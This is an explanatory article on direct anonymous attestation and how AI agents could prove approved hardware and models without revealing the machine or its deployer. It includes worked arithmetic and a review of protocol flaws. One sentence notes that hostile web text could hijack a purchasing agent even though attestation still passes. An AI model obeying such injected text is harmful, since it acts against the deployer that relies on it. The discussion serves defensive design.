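# Direct anonymous attestation for AI agents: proving approved hardware and an approved model without identifying the machine or its deployer

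## What the agent has to prove, and why ordinary attestation identifies it

Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) is a digital-signature protocol that lets a computer prove it contains genuine, certified security hardware without revealing which computer it is. Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen designed it for the trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip or firmware component that holds keys and signs statements about its machine. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), the industry body behind the TPM, adopted DAA in version 1.2 of its specification, as Camenisch recounts in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (2007). DAA is a form of remote attestation, in which a machine sends a distant party a signed statement about its hardware and the software it has loaded.

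Network operators use remote attestation to check routers, and cloud customers use it to check rented servers. Websites could also use it to check AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as sending requests to websites. A website that receives a request from an agent usually has little information about the agent beyond what the agent reports.

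In a hypothetical case, a small firm that makes garden furniture runs a purchasing agent on a virtual machine rented from a cloud company. The agent asks suppliers for prices and places orders. One supplier has had trouble with automated callers and now gives trade prices only to agents that run on approved hardware with an approved open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). The firm, which is the agent's deployer, is willing to prove that its agent qualifies. But it does not want the supplier to learn from the proof that the agent asking about 400 hinges today is the one that asked about 4,000 last month. It also does not want two suppliers to discover, by comparing records, that they are bidding against each other.

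### Four claims in one requirement

The supplier's condition sounds like a single requirement, but it contains four claims:

- The hardware is genuine. A known manufacturer made the processor or security chip, and it holds a key that software cannot copy out.
- The software is approved. The firmware, operating system and agent program are versions that someone has vetted.
- The model is approved. The program has loaded the weights of the named model, unaltered.
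- The agent on the line is the one the evidence describes. The messages reaching the supplier come from inside that machine, and come from it now.

Proving one of these claims does not prove the others. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes an agent that presents valid, correctly issued credentials while running a compromised model. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) survey current identity systems for agents and reach a similar view. They distinguish the trained model, the configured agent with its prompt and tools, the running process, and the authority that a person has delegated to it. They conclude that existing mechanisms authenticate the container but do not check the weights or the prompt.

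By contrast, the design in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks the model but not the host machine. It compares the model, each tool and a hash of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) with approved versions, and refuses to run the agent if anything differs. The design is a simulation, and its checks run in the same process as the agent. It also does not measure the program binary or produce a signed report, so a distant supplier would have to take the result on trust.

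People easily overlook that the agent must also prove that the evidence describes the machine it is running on. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could run a tampered agent on one machine and an honest agent on another, forward the supplier's challenge to the honest machine, and pass off that machine's accurate evidence as the tampered agent's own.

None of the four claims is about whether the agent behaves well. If hostile text on a web page hijacks the purchasing agent, its code and weights are still the approved ones, so attestation still succeeds, as Otsuka and colleagues point out.

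### Hashes, keys and measurements

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. Changing one byte of the file changes the hash, and for a sound function nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash. A hash of a model's weights therefore identifies those exact weights. To make a digital signature, the signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A certificate is an authority's signed statement about a public key, such as that it belongs to a TPM from a particular manufacturer.

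TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) allows a TPM to be a separate chip or code that the main processor runs in a protected mode. Either way it has an endorsement key, which is unique to that TPM and which the manufacturer can certify. It also has platform configuration registers, each just large enough for one hash. Software cannot write a chosen value into a register. It can only "extend" it:

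new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function, ‖ means joining end to end, and a measurement is the hash of some code, configuration or data, recorded when the machine loads it. When the machine starts, a small first program measures the next program before running it, that program does the same for its successor, and so on up to the operating system and beyond. Each register value depends on all the measurements that went into it and their order, so software that loads late cannot erase the record of what loaded before it. Nothing measures the first program, so the verifier has to trust it.

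A register holds one hash, which may represent thousands of measurements, so the machine also keeps an event log that lists them individually. The log needs no signature because anyone can recompute the hash from its entries and check it against the register.

The purchasing agent faces an extra difficulty because its machine belongs to somebody else. A confidential virtual machine partly addresses this: the processor encrypts its memory and isolates it from the host's operating system and management software. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are the best-known versions. Phones use related technology; *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that they check fingerprints or faces in protected hardware areas. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how such a processor signs a report on the software state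 at launch, using a key whose certificates lead back to the manufacturer. The report does for the virtual machine roughly what a TPM's report does for a physical one, and "quote" refers to both.

### An ordinary quote, step by step

*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes the usual exchange for equipment such as routers. Adapted to a purchasing agent on a machine with a TPM, the exchange works as follows.

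1. A software publisher, or some other authority that the supplier accepts, signs a list of reference values, the measurements it declares acceptable.
2. The firm's machine starts, and each stage measures the next. In this case one of the later measurements is a hash of the model's weights.
3. The agent calls the supplier. The supplier's server, acting as verifier, answers with a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
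4. The TPM puts the register values and the nonce into one structure and signs it with an attestation key. The signed structure is the quote. The machine sends it to the supplier with the event log and a certificate for the key.
5. The verifier checks the signature, then the nonce, which shows that the quote is not a recording of an old one. It recomputes the register values from the log, compares the entries with the reference values, and rejects evidence that took too long to arrive.

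An attestation key is a restricted key, which means it signs only data that the TPM has hashed. The TPM begins every quote with a fixed marker and refuses to use the key to sign outside data that starts with that marker. Malicious software on the machine therefore cannot write a false quote and have the TPM sign it, and can only prevent the TPM from sending a quote.

Checking the signature identifies the machine. The verifier needs the public key to check the signature, and needs the certificate to trust the public key. In the scheme of Fedorkow and colleagues, each device has its own key, and the certificate contains the device's serial number. This is deliberate, because the owner of a network wants to know which router is answering. Fedorkow and colleagues restrict the scheme to "non-privacy-preserving applications" and write that "attestation and identity are inextricably linked".

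They have a good reason for saying so, because the serial number is also their defence against a relayed quote. One certificate is used to secure the connection and another to verify the quote, and the verifier checks that both name the same device. The verifier therefore relies on the machine's name to establish that the quote comes from the machine at the other end of the connection. An anonymous scheme has to establish this another way. For example, it can hash the connection's public key together with the nonce and put the result in the quote's field for caller-supplied data. This ties the quote to the connection, provided that the approved software keeps the connection's private key inside the machine.

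An ordinary quote would not be anonymous even without the serial number, because the same public key would come with every quote. The supplier would recognise the machine on its second visit, and two suppliers could match it across their records. TCG likewise warns that direct use of the endorsement key could let others combine activity logs and draw personal information from them. A quote also reports how often the TPM has been reset and restarted and which firmware version it runs. That combination may be unique, so TPM 2.0 normally disguises these numbers with an offset that differs for each key.

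A key identifies only a machine, but the first order with a delivery address links the name of the firm using that machine to the key, and so to every price enquiry the machine has made under it.

### Two early remedies

The simplest way to hide which machine signed is to put the same private key into every TPM, but Camenisch explains why this would never work in practice. All signatures would verify under one public key, so the supplier would learn only that some TPM signed. Once somebody extracted the key from a single TPM and published it, however, verifiers could no longer tell real TPMs from imitations, and revoking the key would shut out every honest machine along with the forgers. A usable scheme therefore has to hide the machine among many others and still let verifiers exclude a single compromised device.

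TCG's first solution was an intermediary called the privacy certification authority, or Privacy CA, which keeps a list of the endorsement keys of all valid TPMs. When the purchasing agent's machine needs to attest, its TPM generates a fresh attestation key, sends the public half to the authority, and uses the endorsement key to show that the request comes from a listed TPM. The authority then certifies the new key without naming the machine, and the machine presents that certificate to the supplier. If someone reports a leaked endorsement key, the authority removes it from the list. The authority can also refuse requests if the same endorsement key is used to request suspiciously many certificates.

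This improves on the ordinary quote, but the authority becomes a bottleneck. A machine that reuses a certified key can be recognised by it, so it needs a new certificate for each interaction that must not be linked to earlier ones. If an agent approaches fifty suppliers in a morning and no two of them should be able to match their records, it must go to the authority fifty times. The authority must therefore always be online, yet remain as secure as a certification authority that normally stays offline.

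The authority's records also connect each certificate to an endorsement key, so a supplier that colludes with the authority, or gets the records some other way, can trace a quote to one TPM. Suppliers must also trust the authority to certify only genuine TPMs. In *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms* (2004), Camenisch considers these demands for trust a worse defect than the need for constant availability, because it was unclear who would provide such a service.

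### What DAA guarantees instead

DAA still relies on an authority, called the issuer, but the issuer takes no part in individual transactions. It checks the machine once and signs a secret that the machine holds, and this signature is the DAA credential. From then on, the machine proves to each verifier that it has a credential from that issuer, without disclosing the credential or the secret. The verifier needs only the issuer's public key, which is the same for every machine in the group.

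DAA is a kind of group signature, a scheme in which any member can sign for the group without revealing which member signed. Group signatures commonly include an "opening" key that lets a designated party identify the signer, but DAA has no such key. Birkholz, Newton and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture*, a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, explain that the machine randomises its credential at each use, so the issuer cannot recognise it afterwards, even by colluding with a verifier. They add that the group must be large enough and the rest of the evidence must not be unique to the machine. For example, an anonymous signature on a one-of-a-kind list of software would identify the machine just as a serial number would.

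With each signature the machine sends a pseudonym, N = ζᶠ, which it computes from its secret f and a base ζ. The same secret and base always give the same pseudonym. If the machine picks ζ at random each time, its pseudonym changes each time. If it instead derives ζ from an agreed string, called the basename, and that string is the supplier's name, the supplier can recognise a returning machine but cannot match its pseudonym with the one another supplier sees.

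The user only partly controls what others can link. Camenisch treats accepting a random base as a matter of the verifier's policy, and a supplier that wants to limit enquiries per machine has a reason to refuse one. The firm can then accept a linkable pseudonym or use another supplier. With a fixed base for each verifier, DAA gives less privacy than the Privacy CA did, as Camenisch conceded in 2004, because the older scheme allowed a new certificate for every transaction. A basename that changes daily gives a level of privacy between the two.

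### The mathematics in outline

DAA relies on a calculation that is easy in only one direction. Given a number g and an exponent x, a computer can quickly find y = gˣ in a finite group. Recovering x, the discrete logarithm of y, is infeasible if the group is large and well chosen, so the pseudonym ζᶠ does not reveal f.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The simplest relevant example is Schnorr's protocol, in which a prover shows that it knows a secret number x without disclosing it. A small example uses remainders after division by 23 and the base g = 2, whose powers repeat every 11 steps, so exponents count modulo 11. If the secret is x = 7, the public value y is the remainder of 2⁷ = 128, which is 13.

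1. The prover picks a random r, say 5, and sends t = gʳ = 32, which leaves 9.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c, say 3.
3. The prover answers s = r − cx = 5 − 21 = −16, which is 6 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that gˢ · yᶜ equals t. Here 2⁶ leaves 18, 13³ leaves 12, and 18 × 12 = 216 leaves 9, as it should.

A prover who could answer two different challenges for the same t could compute x from the two answers, so someone who doesn't know x can succeed only by guessing the challenge in advance. An honest verifier learns nothing about x, because it could have chosen s and c itself and computed a matching t, producing an exchange that looks just like a real one. To turn the protocol into a signature on a message, the prover replaces the verifier's challenge with a hash of g, y, t and the message.

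A plain Schnorr signature identifies its signer because the verifier needs the signer's public key y, which never changes. In DAA, the prover therefore proves that it knows a secret and an issuer's signature on that secret, without revealing either, and that the same secret is the exponent in the pseudonym.

The original DAA did this with RSA-style arithmetic, RSA being an older public-key system. The elliptic-curve versions use a pairing, a function e that takes one element from each of two groups and returns an element of a third, such that e(Pᵃ, Qᵇ) = e(P, Q)ᵃᵇ. A verifier can use a pairing to check that hidden exponents have the right multiplicative relation without learning them, as it must to verify an issuer's signature on a hidden value.

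### Hidden from whom

The deployer may want to hide from several parties, and DAA helps more against some than others. It hides the machine's identity from the supplier and permits only the linking that the basename allows. The supplier still sees the call's network address, any account the agent logs into, and the payment. The furniture firm benefits mostly before it places an order, while the agent is comparing prices. If other websites pool their records with the supplier's, they find different pseudonyms under different basenames, but they can also compare network addresses.

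The issuer examined the machine at enrolment, so it knows that the machine has a credential and perhaps who rents it, but it cannot tell from the signatures where the machine has used the credential.

The cloud host knows the firm as a paying customer and carries the agent's traffic. A confidential virtual machine stops the host from reading the agent's memory but does not hide which websites the agent calls. The protocol itself also has a limit, because all of a TPM's communication passes through the computer that contains it. Camenisch points out that corrupt software on that computer can always destroy anonymity by adding an identifier to each message. Anonymity returns when the owner removes the corrupt software, but a firm that rents its machine controls only some of the software in the path. A firm that needs to hide its dealings from its cloud host needs something other than DAA.

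## Enrolling a machine with an issuer

A machine gets its DAA credential by running a protocol called "join" with the issuer, which signs the machine's secret without seeing it. Birkholz and colleagues treat join as ordinary attestation with the issuer as verifier. The machine identifies itself, and the issuer decides under its own policy whether to admit it.

A machine with its own TPM starts from its endorsement key, whereas a confidential virtual machine has to start from the processor's certified key.

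Before any machine enrols, the issuer creates a key pair. In the pairing-based scheme that most of this section follows, the private key is two random numbers, x and y. The public key is X = g₂ˣ and Y = g₂ʸ, where g₂ is a fixed element of the pairing's second input group. The issuer also publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it knows x and y, and each machine checks this proof before first using the key.

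### The join protocol, step by step

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm* (2022), a standard for devices that log people in to websites, describes the exchange for a TPM 2.0. A simplified version follows.

1. The issuer sends the machine a nonce.
2. The TPM picks a random secret key, tsk, and computes the public key tpk = gᵗˢᵏ. The secret stays inside the TPM.
3. The TPM proves with Schnorr's protocol that it knows tsk. The hash that replaces the verifier's challenge covers the issuer's nonce, so nobody can reuse an old proof.
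4. The host (the computer around the TPM) sends the issuer tpk, the proof, a description of the new key and the TPM's endorsement certificate.
5. The issuer traces the certificate back to the manufacturer and checks that this endorsement key has not enrolled before. It then checks the proof and the description.
6. The issuer signs tpk, which produces the credential, and locks the credential so that only a TPM holding both the endorsement key and the new key can open it.
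7. The TPM unlocks the credential. The host checks it against the issuer's public key and stores it.

The description in step 4 includes a set of flags that the TPM enforces. The issuer requires these flags to show that the TPM generated the secret itself, that the secret cannot move to another device, and that the key is restricted. Without the first two conditions, an owner could generate a secret in software, load it into one genuine TPM, enrol, and copy the secret to many machines that have no TPM.

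### Tying the new key to the endorsement key

An endorsement certificate proves little by itself, because anyone who has seen it can send a copy. An attacker could generate a secret in software and attach a real TPM's certificate to the request. The issuer needs evidence that the same chip holds both the secret and the endorsement key. A TPM can usually use its endorsement key only for decryption, so it shows that it holds the key by decrypting a message encrypted to that key.

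The issuer picks a random seed and encrypts it with the public endorsement key. It then combines the seed with the new key's "name", a hash of the key's public description, to derive the keys that lock the credential. The TPM decrypts the seed and repeats the derivation with the name of the key it has loaded. If the request described a key that this TPM does not hold, the names differ and the credential stays locked. The tpm2-tools manual page *tpm2_makecredential(1)* describes the result as a guarantee that both keys are on the same TPM.

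FIDO's version encrypts the credential itself, so the TPM does not have to send a reply, and an impostor receives a file it cannot decrypt. In the original DAA scheme, the TPM replies before the issuer signs. The issuer encrypts a nonce to the endorsement key, and the TPM returns a hash of that nonce together with a value that commits the TPM to its secret.

*A Symbolic Analysis of ECC-based Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Whitefield, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used an automated protocol prover to check an international standard for the pairing-based scheme. The standard leaves the protection of the join messages to a separate recommended method, which the analysis included. The combination was secure as long as every TPM was honest, but once an attacker had compromised one TPM, the issuer could no longer reliably authenticate any other.

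In that version, neither the encrypted challenge nor the reply identifies the endorsement key it belongs to. An attacker with one leaked endorsement key can decrypt the issuer's challenge, encrypt it again for an honest TPM, and present that TPM's reply as its own. The issuer then sends the attacker the credential for the honest machine's secret. Whitefield and colleagues proposed a small change, taken from an earlier Privacy CA protocol, and proved that it stops the attack.

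### The credential and its two checks

The pairing-based credential has four parts, each an element of the first pairing group (^ marks a longer exponent):

- A is random.
- B = Aʸ
- C = A^(x + x·y·tsk)
- D = Bᵗˢᵏ

The issuer has to compute C and D without knowing tsk, so it uses tpk instead. It picks a random number r and sets A = gʳ and B = Aʸ. It then computes D = tpk^(r·y), which equals Bᵗˢᵏ because tpk = gᵗˢᵏ and B = g^(r·y). Likewise, it computes C = Aˣ · tpk^(r·x·y). Cryptographers say that the issuer signs the secret "blindly" because it signs tsk without knowing it.

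This example again uses remainders after division by 23, with base 2, secret 7 and public key 13. Suppose the issuer's private key is x = 3 and y = 4, and r = 5. Then A = 2⁵ leaves 9, and B = 9⁴ leaves 6. Exponents can be reduced modulo 11, so r·y = 20 becomes 9 and r·x·y = 60 becomes 5. Then D = 13⁹ leaves 3, and C = 9³ · 13⁵ reduces to 16 × 4 = 64, which leaves 18. The credential (A, B, C, D) is (9, 6, 18, 3). Since 6⁷ also leaves 3, D equals B raised to the secret, even though the issuer computed D from the public key without using the secret.

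Someone who knew x and y could check the credential directly by testing whether B = Aʸ and C = (A·D)ˣ. The machine knows only X and Y, so it uses the pairing, which lets an exponent move from one input to the other. The first check is e(A, Y) = e(B, g₂):

e(A, Y) = e(A, g₂ʸ) = e(A, g₂)ʸ = e(Aʸ, g₂) = e(B, g₂)

The second is e(A·D, X) = e(C, g₂). Since D = Bᵗˢᵏ = A^(y·tsk), the product A·D equals A^(1 + y·tsk), and so:

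e(A·D, X) = e(A^(1 + y·tsk), g₂ˣ) = e(A^(x + x·y·tsk), g₂) = e(C, g₂)

The machine must also check that A is not the group's identity element, because four identity elements would pass both tests. Forging a credential means finding A, B and C that fit a secret the issuer never signed. The LRSW assumption, named after its four authors' initials, is that nobody can do this, even after seeing many valid credentials for other secrets.

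Letting the issuer choose A freely causes a problem when the TPM signs. The TPM has to use B as a base, so it must raise a point that somebody else chose to the power tsk. Camenisch, Chen and colleagues explain in *One TPM to Bind Them All* that a malicious host can exploit this to gather information about tsk. On the type of curve that TPMs use for DAA, this can remove a third of the bits of security, so a 256-bit curve meant to withstand about 2¹²⁸ steps of computation would withstand only 2⁸⁵.

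Their remedy also uses the issuer's nonce to generate B. The TPM hashes the nonce to a point on the curve, B, and returns D = Bᵗˢᵏ. The issuer completes the credential with A = B^(1/y) and C = (A·D)ˣ, which satisfy the same equations. Nobody can control the hash's output, so returning D reveals nothing useful. The FIDO standard also constructs B this way, but says that using it with a TPM 2.0 does not fix the chip's own weaknesses. It also warns against one of the TPM's standard 256-bit curves, whose security newer attacks have reduced to about 96 bits.

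### How the RSA and pairing-based credentials compare

In the original scheme and its two main successors, the issuer signs a secret without seeing it. The schemes differ in the arithmetic they use and in how much of it the TPM has to do.

| Scheme | Credential | Cost to the TPM |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (2004) | (A, e, v), with Aᵉ · R₀^f₀ · R₁^f₁ · Sᵛ = Z modulo n | Arithmetic with a 2,048-bit modulus; v alone takes 2,536 bits |
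| LRSW | (A, B, C, D) | Much shorter keys and signatures, for a similar amount of computation |
| q-SDH | (A, e, s), with A^(e + x) = g₁ · h₀ˢ · tpk · h₁^a₁ · h₂^a₂ … | About a fifth of the work of an earlier pairing scheme, and less code |

In the RSA scheme, n, R₀, R₁, S and Z make up the issuer's public key, and f₀ and f₁ are two 104-bit halves of the TPM's secret. The TPM keeps the secret and v, while the host keeps A and e, so neither can use the credential alone. The example sizes Camenisch gives for a secure version are large for a small chip. The security proof fails if too many machines enrol at once, so the issuer should handle only about 20 to 30 at a time and finish each batch before starting the next.

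*Simplified Security Notions of Direct Anonymous Attestation and a Concrete Scheme* (Brickell, Chen and Li, 2008) moved DAA to pairings under the LRSW assumption, which mainly saved space. *A Pairing-Based DAA Scheme Further Reducing TPM Resources* (Brickell and Li, 2010) then cut the computation with a scheme that relies on the q-SDH (strong Diffie–Hellman) assumption. Brickell and Li describe it as about five times as efficient as a scheme Chen had recently published.

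With TPM 2.0, the choice between LRSW and q-SDH affects the chip less, because the TPM runs one small core protocol, essentially Schnorr's proof, and the host builds either kind of signature around it. The main advantage of a q-SDH credential is that its extra terms let the issuer certify facts (a₁, a₂ and so on) along with the secret. Camenisch and colleagues recommend q-SDH for any credential that must carry such facts, because adding them to an LRSW credential is much less efficient.

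### What the issuer learns, and why it cannot use it later

At enrolment, the issuer identifies the TPM from its endorsement certificate, which also shows the TPM's manufacturer and model. The issuer also learns when the machine enrolled and from which network address. It sees tpk, knows the credential it issued, and can look up whether the machine has enrolled before. If the furniture firm pays for the service or logs in to it, the issuer learns the firm's name too.

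The issuer might keep all of this, later obtain a supplier's records, and try to match a signature to a machine. Each signature contains a randomised credential, in which the machine has raised all four parts to the same fresh random power. S and W are the randomised versions of B and D in one signature. The issuer's private key doesn't help, because x and y relate the parts of every valid credential in the same way. Only tsk distinguishes one machine from another, so the issuer would have to tell whether the exponent that turns B into D also turns S into W, without knowing that exponent. This is the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently in suitable groups.

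A pairing that took both inputs from the first group would make the problem easy, since anyone could test whether e(B, W) = e(D, S). That is one reason to use a pairing with two different groups. The argument also depends on tsk staying secret, because anyone who learns it can compute Sᵗˢᵏ and recognise the machine's signatures, including old ones.

A manufacturer might have kept a copy of tsk or built a TPM that leaks it. To guard against this, Camenisch and colleagues have the host choose a second secret at enrolment. The issuer then signs the sum of the two secrets, so knowing tsk is not enough to recognise the machine.

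A flaw in the original scheme let an issuer recognise machines. During join, the TPM sent the issuer a pseudonym computed from its secret and the issuer's basename. Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2015), in *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, showed that privacy fails if a verifier uses the same basename, because the machine then sends the verifier the pseudonym the issuer already has on file with the machine's endorsement key. This could easily happen by accident, for example if a supplier ran its own issuer and used its company name as the basename for both. The fix puts a 0 before the basename when hashing it for join and a 1 when hashing it for signing, so the two pseudonyms never match. Smyth and colleagues verified the repaired scheme with an automated prover.

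### Choosing when to enrol

The mathematics hides which machine signed, but the timing of its enrolment can still help identify it. Suppose the furniture firm starts a fresh machine every morning, enrols it at 09:02 and uses it to send a price enquiry at 09:05. The issuer logs the machine's identity at 09:02, and the supplier logs an anonymous enquiry three minutes later. Any enrolled machine could have sent the enquiry, but if most new machines start work soon after enrolling, someone comparing the two logs would first suspect those that enrolled in the preceding few minutes.

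Repeated enrolment makes the guess much better. If 10,000 machines each enrol once a day at random times, about 21 of them do so in any three-minute window. If the supplier can tell that it is dealing with the same customer on two days, perhaps from an account, it can compare the windows from both days. Each of the 20 other machines in the first window has about a 0.2% chance of falling in the second, so two days of records are usually enough to single out the firm's machine.

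The firm can avoid this by enrolling well before the agent's first call, with a random delay in between. FIDO also allows enrolment in the factory, where the issuer needs no online service and knows the device is genuine because it is physically there. Nobody knows at that point who will use the machine, but the credential can certify only what was true on the production line.

### Choosing how often to renew

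In the FIDO standard, a device enrols once in its lifetime, and the issuer rejects any endorsement key that has already enrolled. This protects suppliers that limit enquiries per machine, because a machine that could enrol again with a new secret would get new pseudonyms and escape any limit or ban. But on a computer with a TPM, the host stores the credential, so an honest firm that wipes the disk without a backup loses the credential and cannot get another.

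Camenisch describes a more flexible rule for the original scheme. The issuer compares the pseudonym it receives during join with those it has already accepted from the same TPM. It reissues a credential if the pseudonym matches one of them, and limits how many new pseudonyms each TPM may have. The comparison requires the issuer to keep the same basename. *A method for unbounded verification of privacy-type properties* (2017) points out that a fresh issuer basename makes a join session unlinkable to earlier ones, but the issuer then couldn't match the pseudonym to one it had already accepted.

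If a cloud company rents a machine to a new firm and the TPM keeps its old secret, the new firm inherits the previous tenant's pseudonyms and any bans suppliers placed on them. Creating a new secret for each tenant prevents this, but a banned firm could then escape its ban by renting again.

An issuer can also put an expiry date in each credential, so that it can stop renewing credentials for a model that turns out to have a flaw. Each renewal adds an entry to the issuer's log, and the expiry date can itself identify a machine if it is set to the second, such as 90 days after the moment of enrolment. The issuer can avoid this by giving every credential the same end-of-quarter date. Alternatively, the machine can use an additional proof to show that its credential is still valid without revealing the date.

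### Choosing which hardware facts to certify

Besides checking that the hardware is genuine, a supplier may want to know who made it or which hardware model it is. The FIDO Alliance found that some devices, such as TPMs, cannot include their model in what they sign, so it requires issuers to use a separate key for each model. The verifier learns the model from which key verifies the signature. As a result, each model has its own anonymity set. If an issuer has enrolled 20,000 machines and twelve are of a discontinued model, a verifier can narrow a signature from one of those twelve down to that group.

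With a q-SDH credential, the machine can choose which certified facts to disclose. It can, for example, show its manufacturer and hide its hardware model. This helps only if the supplier doesn't require all of them. But if the credential certifies only that the machine has a genuine TPM, and researchers then find a flaw in one TPM model, the supplier cannot refuse that model alone. It has to accept the flawed machines or reject the issuer's whole group.

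A long-lived credential is a poor place to record facts that change. A machine might update its firmware the day after it enrols, and a credential that included the firmware version would keep certifying the old one until the credential expired. The credential doesn't need to include the version, because a quote already reports the one in use.

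## Signing and checking an anonymous attestation

Once a machine has its credential, it can attest to any number of suppliers without contacting the issuer again. The machine runs DAA's "sign" algorithm and the supplier runs "verify". Anyone who has two signatures made under the same basename can run "link" to check whether the same machine made both.

Each signature proves that the machine holds the issuer's credential on some secret, and that the same secret produced the pseudonym sent with the signature. The signature also covers a message, which for the purchasing agent is a quote containing the supplier's nonce.

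### Signing, step by step

Camenisch and colleagues describe the TPM's part in signing as three commands: commit, hash and sign. The procedure below uses the four-part credential (A, B, C, D) of the pairing-based scheme.

1. The host picks a fresh random number and raises all four parts of the credential to that power. The results, R, S, T and W, still form a valid credential on the same secret.
2. The host gives the TPM the value S and the basename. The TPM hashes the basename to a group element J, picks a random number r, and returns E = Sʳ, L = Jʳ and the pseudonym K = Jᵗˢᵏ.
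3. The TPM hashes the message together with E, L and the host's other values, which gives the challenge c. It marks c as safe to sign only if it is allowed to sign that message.
4. The host asks for a signature on c. The TPM returns s = r + c·tsk and deletes r.
5. The host combines R, S, T, W, K, c and s into the signature and sends it to the supplier with the quote.

K is the pseudonym and J is the base, which the original scheme writes as N and ζ. The commit command also returns a counter, according to tpm2-tools' *tpm2_commit*. The host passes the counter back in step 4 so that the TPM can find the right r.

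As in Schnorr's protocol, the commitments E and L must come before the challenge c. Because c is a hash covering E and L, changing either commitment changes c.

Camenisch and colleagues proposed revised commands in which the TPM derives B itself and works from it, and the host then raises the result to its random power. The revision also mixes two random numbers into c, one from the TPM and one from the host. The TPM must commit to its number before it sees the host's, so a dishonest TPM cannot use its own number to hide an identifying mark in the signature.

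### How the TPM and the host share the work

The TPM does three exponentiations (for E, L and K), a little hashing, one multiplication and one addition. It computes no pairings and never handles the credential. The host stores the credential, randomises it and assembles the result. This division of work suits a chip with a slow processor and very little memory.

With a q-SDH credential, the TPM does almost the same work. The host hides the credential with two random numbers instead of one, and extends the proof to cover any certified facts it does not disclose.

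The host cannot sign alone, because calculating s requires tsk. Camenisch and colleagues prove that a host cannot produce more signatures than the number of signing requests its TPM has answered. If the host added a second secret at enrolment, it calculates its own contribution to s and adds it to the TPM's. The supplier then checks the signature under the sum of the two secrets, and neither the host nor the TPM needs to know the other's secret.

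### Verifying and linking

The supplier needs the issuer's public key (X, Y), the basename, the quote and the signature. It checks them in this order:

1. It confirms that the basename is the one it asked for, and hashes it to get J.
2. It confirms that R is not the identity element, that e(R, Y) = e(S, g₂), and that e(R·W, X) = e(T, g₂). These are the tests that the machine ran on its credential at enrolment, and raising all four parts to the same power does not affect them.
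3. It calculates E = Sˢ · W⁻ᶜ and L = Jˢ · K⁻ᶜ, hashes them with the message, and accepts only if the result is c.
4. It checks that the secret behind K is not on a list of leaked keys.
5. It examines the quote as it would an ordinary one, comparing the nonce, the event log and the reference values.

The third check works because W = Sᵗˢᵏ, so an honest signature satisfies

Sˢ = S^(r + c·tsk) = Sʳ · (Sᵗˢᵏ)ᶜ = E · Wᶜ

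and the same calculation with J gives Jˢ = L · Kᶜ. A single s has to satisfy both equations, which shows that the secret in the credential is also the secret in the pseudonym.

Anyone can link two signatures by verifying both and comparing their values of K. This takes no secret key, so a company that buys a supplier's old records can do it as easily as the supplier.

### A small worked example

This example again uses remainders after division by 23, with exponents taken modulo 11. A group this small is not secure, because anyone can find the secret by trying every exponent.

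The secret is tsk = 7 and the public key is tpk = 13. The TPM's calculation is easiest to follow with g = 2 and tpk in place of S and W. The TPM picks r = 3 and commits to E = 2³ = 8. If the hash gives c = 5, then s = 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, which is 5 modulo 11. To check this answer, the verifier compares two values:

- gˢ = 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9.
- E · tpkᶜ = 8 × 13⁵. Since 13⁵ leaves 4, the product is 32, which also leaves 9.

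Suppose the supplier's basename hashes to J = 3. The pseudonym is K = 3⁷, which leaves 2, and the second commitment is L = 3³, which leaves 4. The verifier calculates Jˢ = 3⁵, which leaves 13. It then calculates Kᶜ = 2⁵, which leaves 9, and L × Kᶜ = 4 × 9 = 36, which also leaves 13. If another website's basename hashes to J = 4, the same machine's pseudonym there is 4⁷, which leaves 8. In a group of realistic size, nobody could tell that the two pseudonyms came from one secret.

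A real signature cannot include tpk, because the issuer has it on file. The machine instead uses its credential, which was (9, 6, 18, 3) in the earlier example. Raising each part to the random power 6 gives (3, 12, 8, 16), so S = 12 and W = 16. The commitment becomes E = 12³, which leaves 3, while s is still 5. The verifier finds that 12⁵ and 3 × 16⁵ both leave 18. For the next signature, a random power of 9 would turn the same credential into (2, 16, 12, 18).

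The example also shows why the TPM deletes r. If it reused r = 3 with a new challenge, c = 6, it would answer s = 3 + 42 = 45, which is 1 modulo 11. The challenges differ by 1, and the answers differ by 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Anyone with both signatures could divide the difference in answers by the difference in challenges to get the secret, 7.

### Three choices of basename

If each signature uses a fresh random basename, the supplier learns only that an enrolled machine is calling. A machine with an LRSW credential can also omit the pseudonym. This choice suits the furniture firm best, but the supplier cannot use it to limit how many enquiries each machine makes.

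If the basename is always the supplier's name, that supplier can recognise the machine on every visit and enforce a lifetime limit or a ban, but other suppliers see different pseudonyms.

The third choice combines the supplier's name with a period, such as a date. The supplier can then link enquiries made on the same day, but the pseudonym changes at midnight. *Scrappy* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses this kind of basename to limit how often each visitor uses a website. The website announces a time window, such as 10:00 to 11:00, and the visitor's software signs under a basename made from the website's domain and the window. The website keeps a list of the pseudonyms it has seen in that window, refuses any repeat, and deletes the list when the window ends.

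The visitor's software must take the domain from the certificate that secures the connection, because two suppliers could otherwise agree on a shared basename, such as "hardware-trade", and match their pseudonyms. It must also check that the window covers the current time and keep its own list of the windows it has signed for. An honest visitor never signs twice in a window, so the website never gets two signatures that it can link.

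A dishonest website could still try to track people by manipulating the windows. Akama and colleagues describe a website that gives one visitor an unusually long window, then gives a later visitor who may be the same person a window that overlaps it. If the later visitor cannot respond, the two are probably the same person. The visitor's software can detect this because the protocol does not allow windows to overlap.

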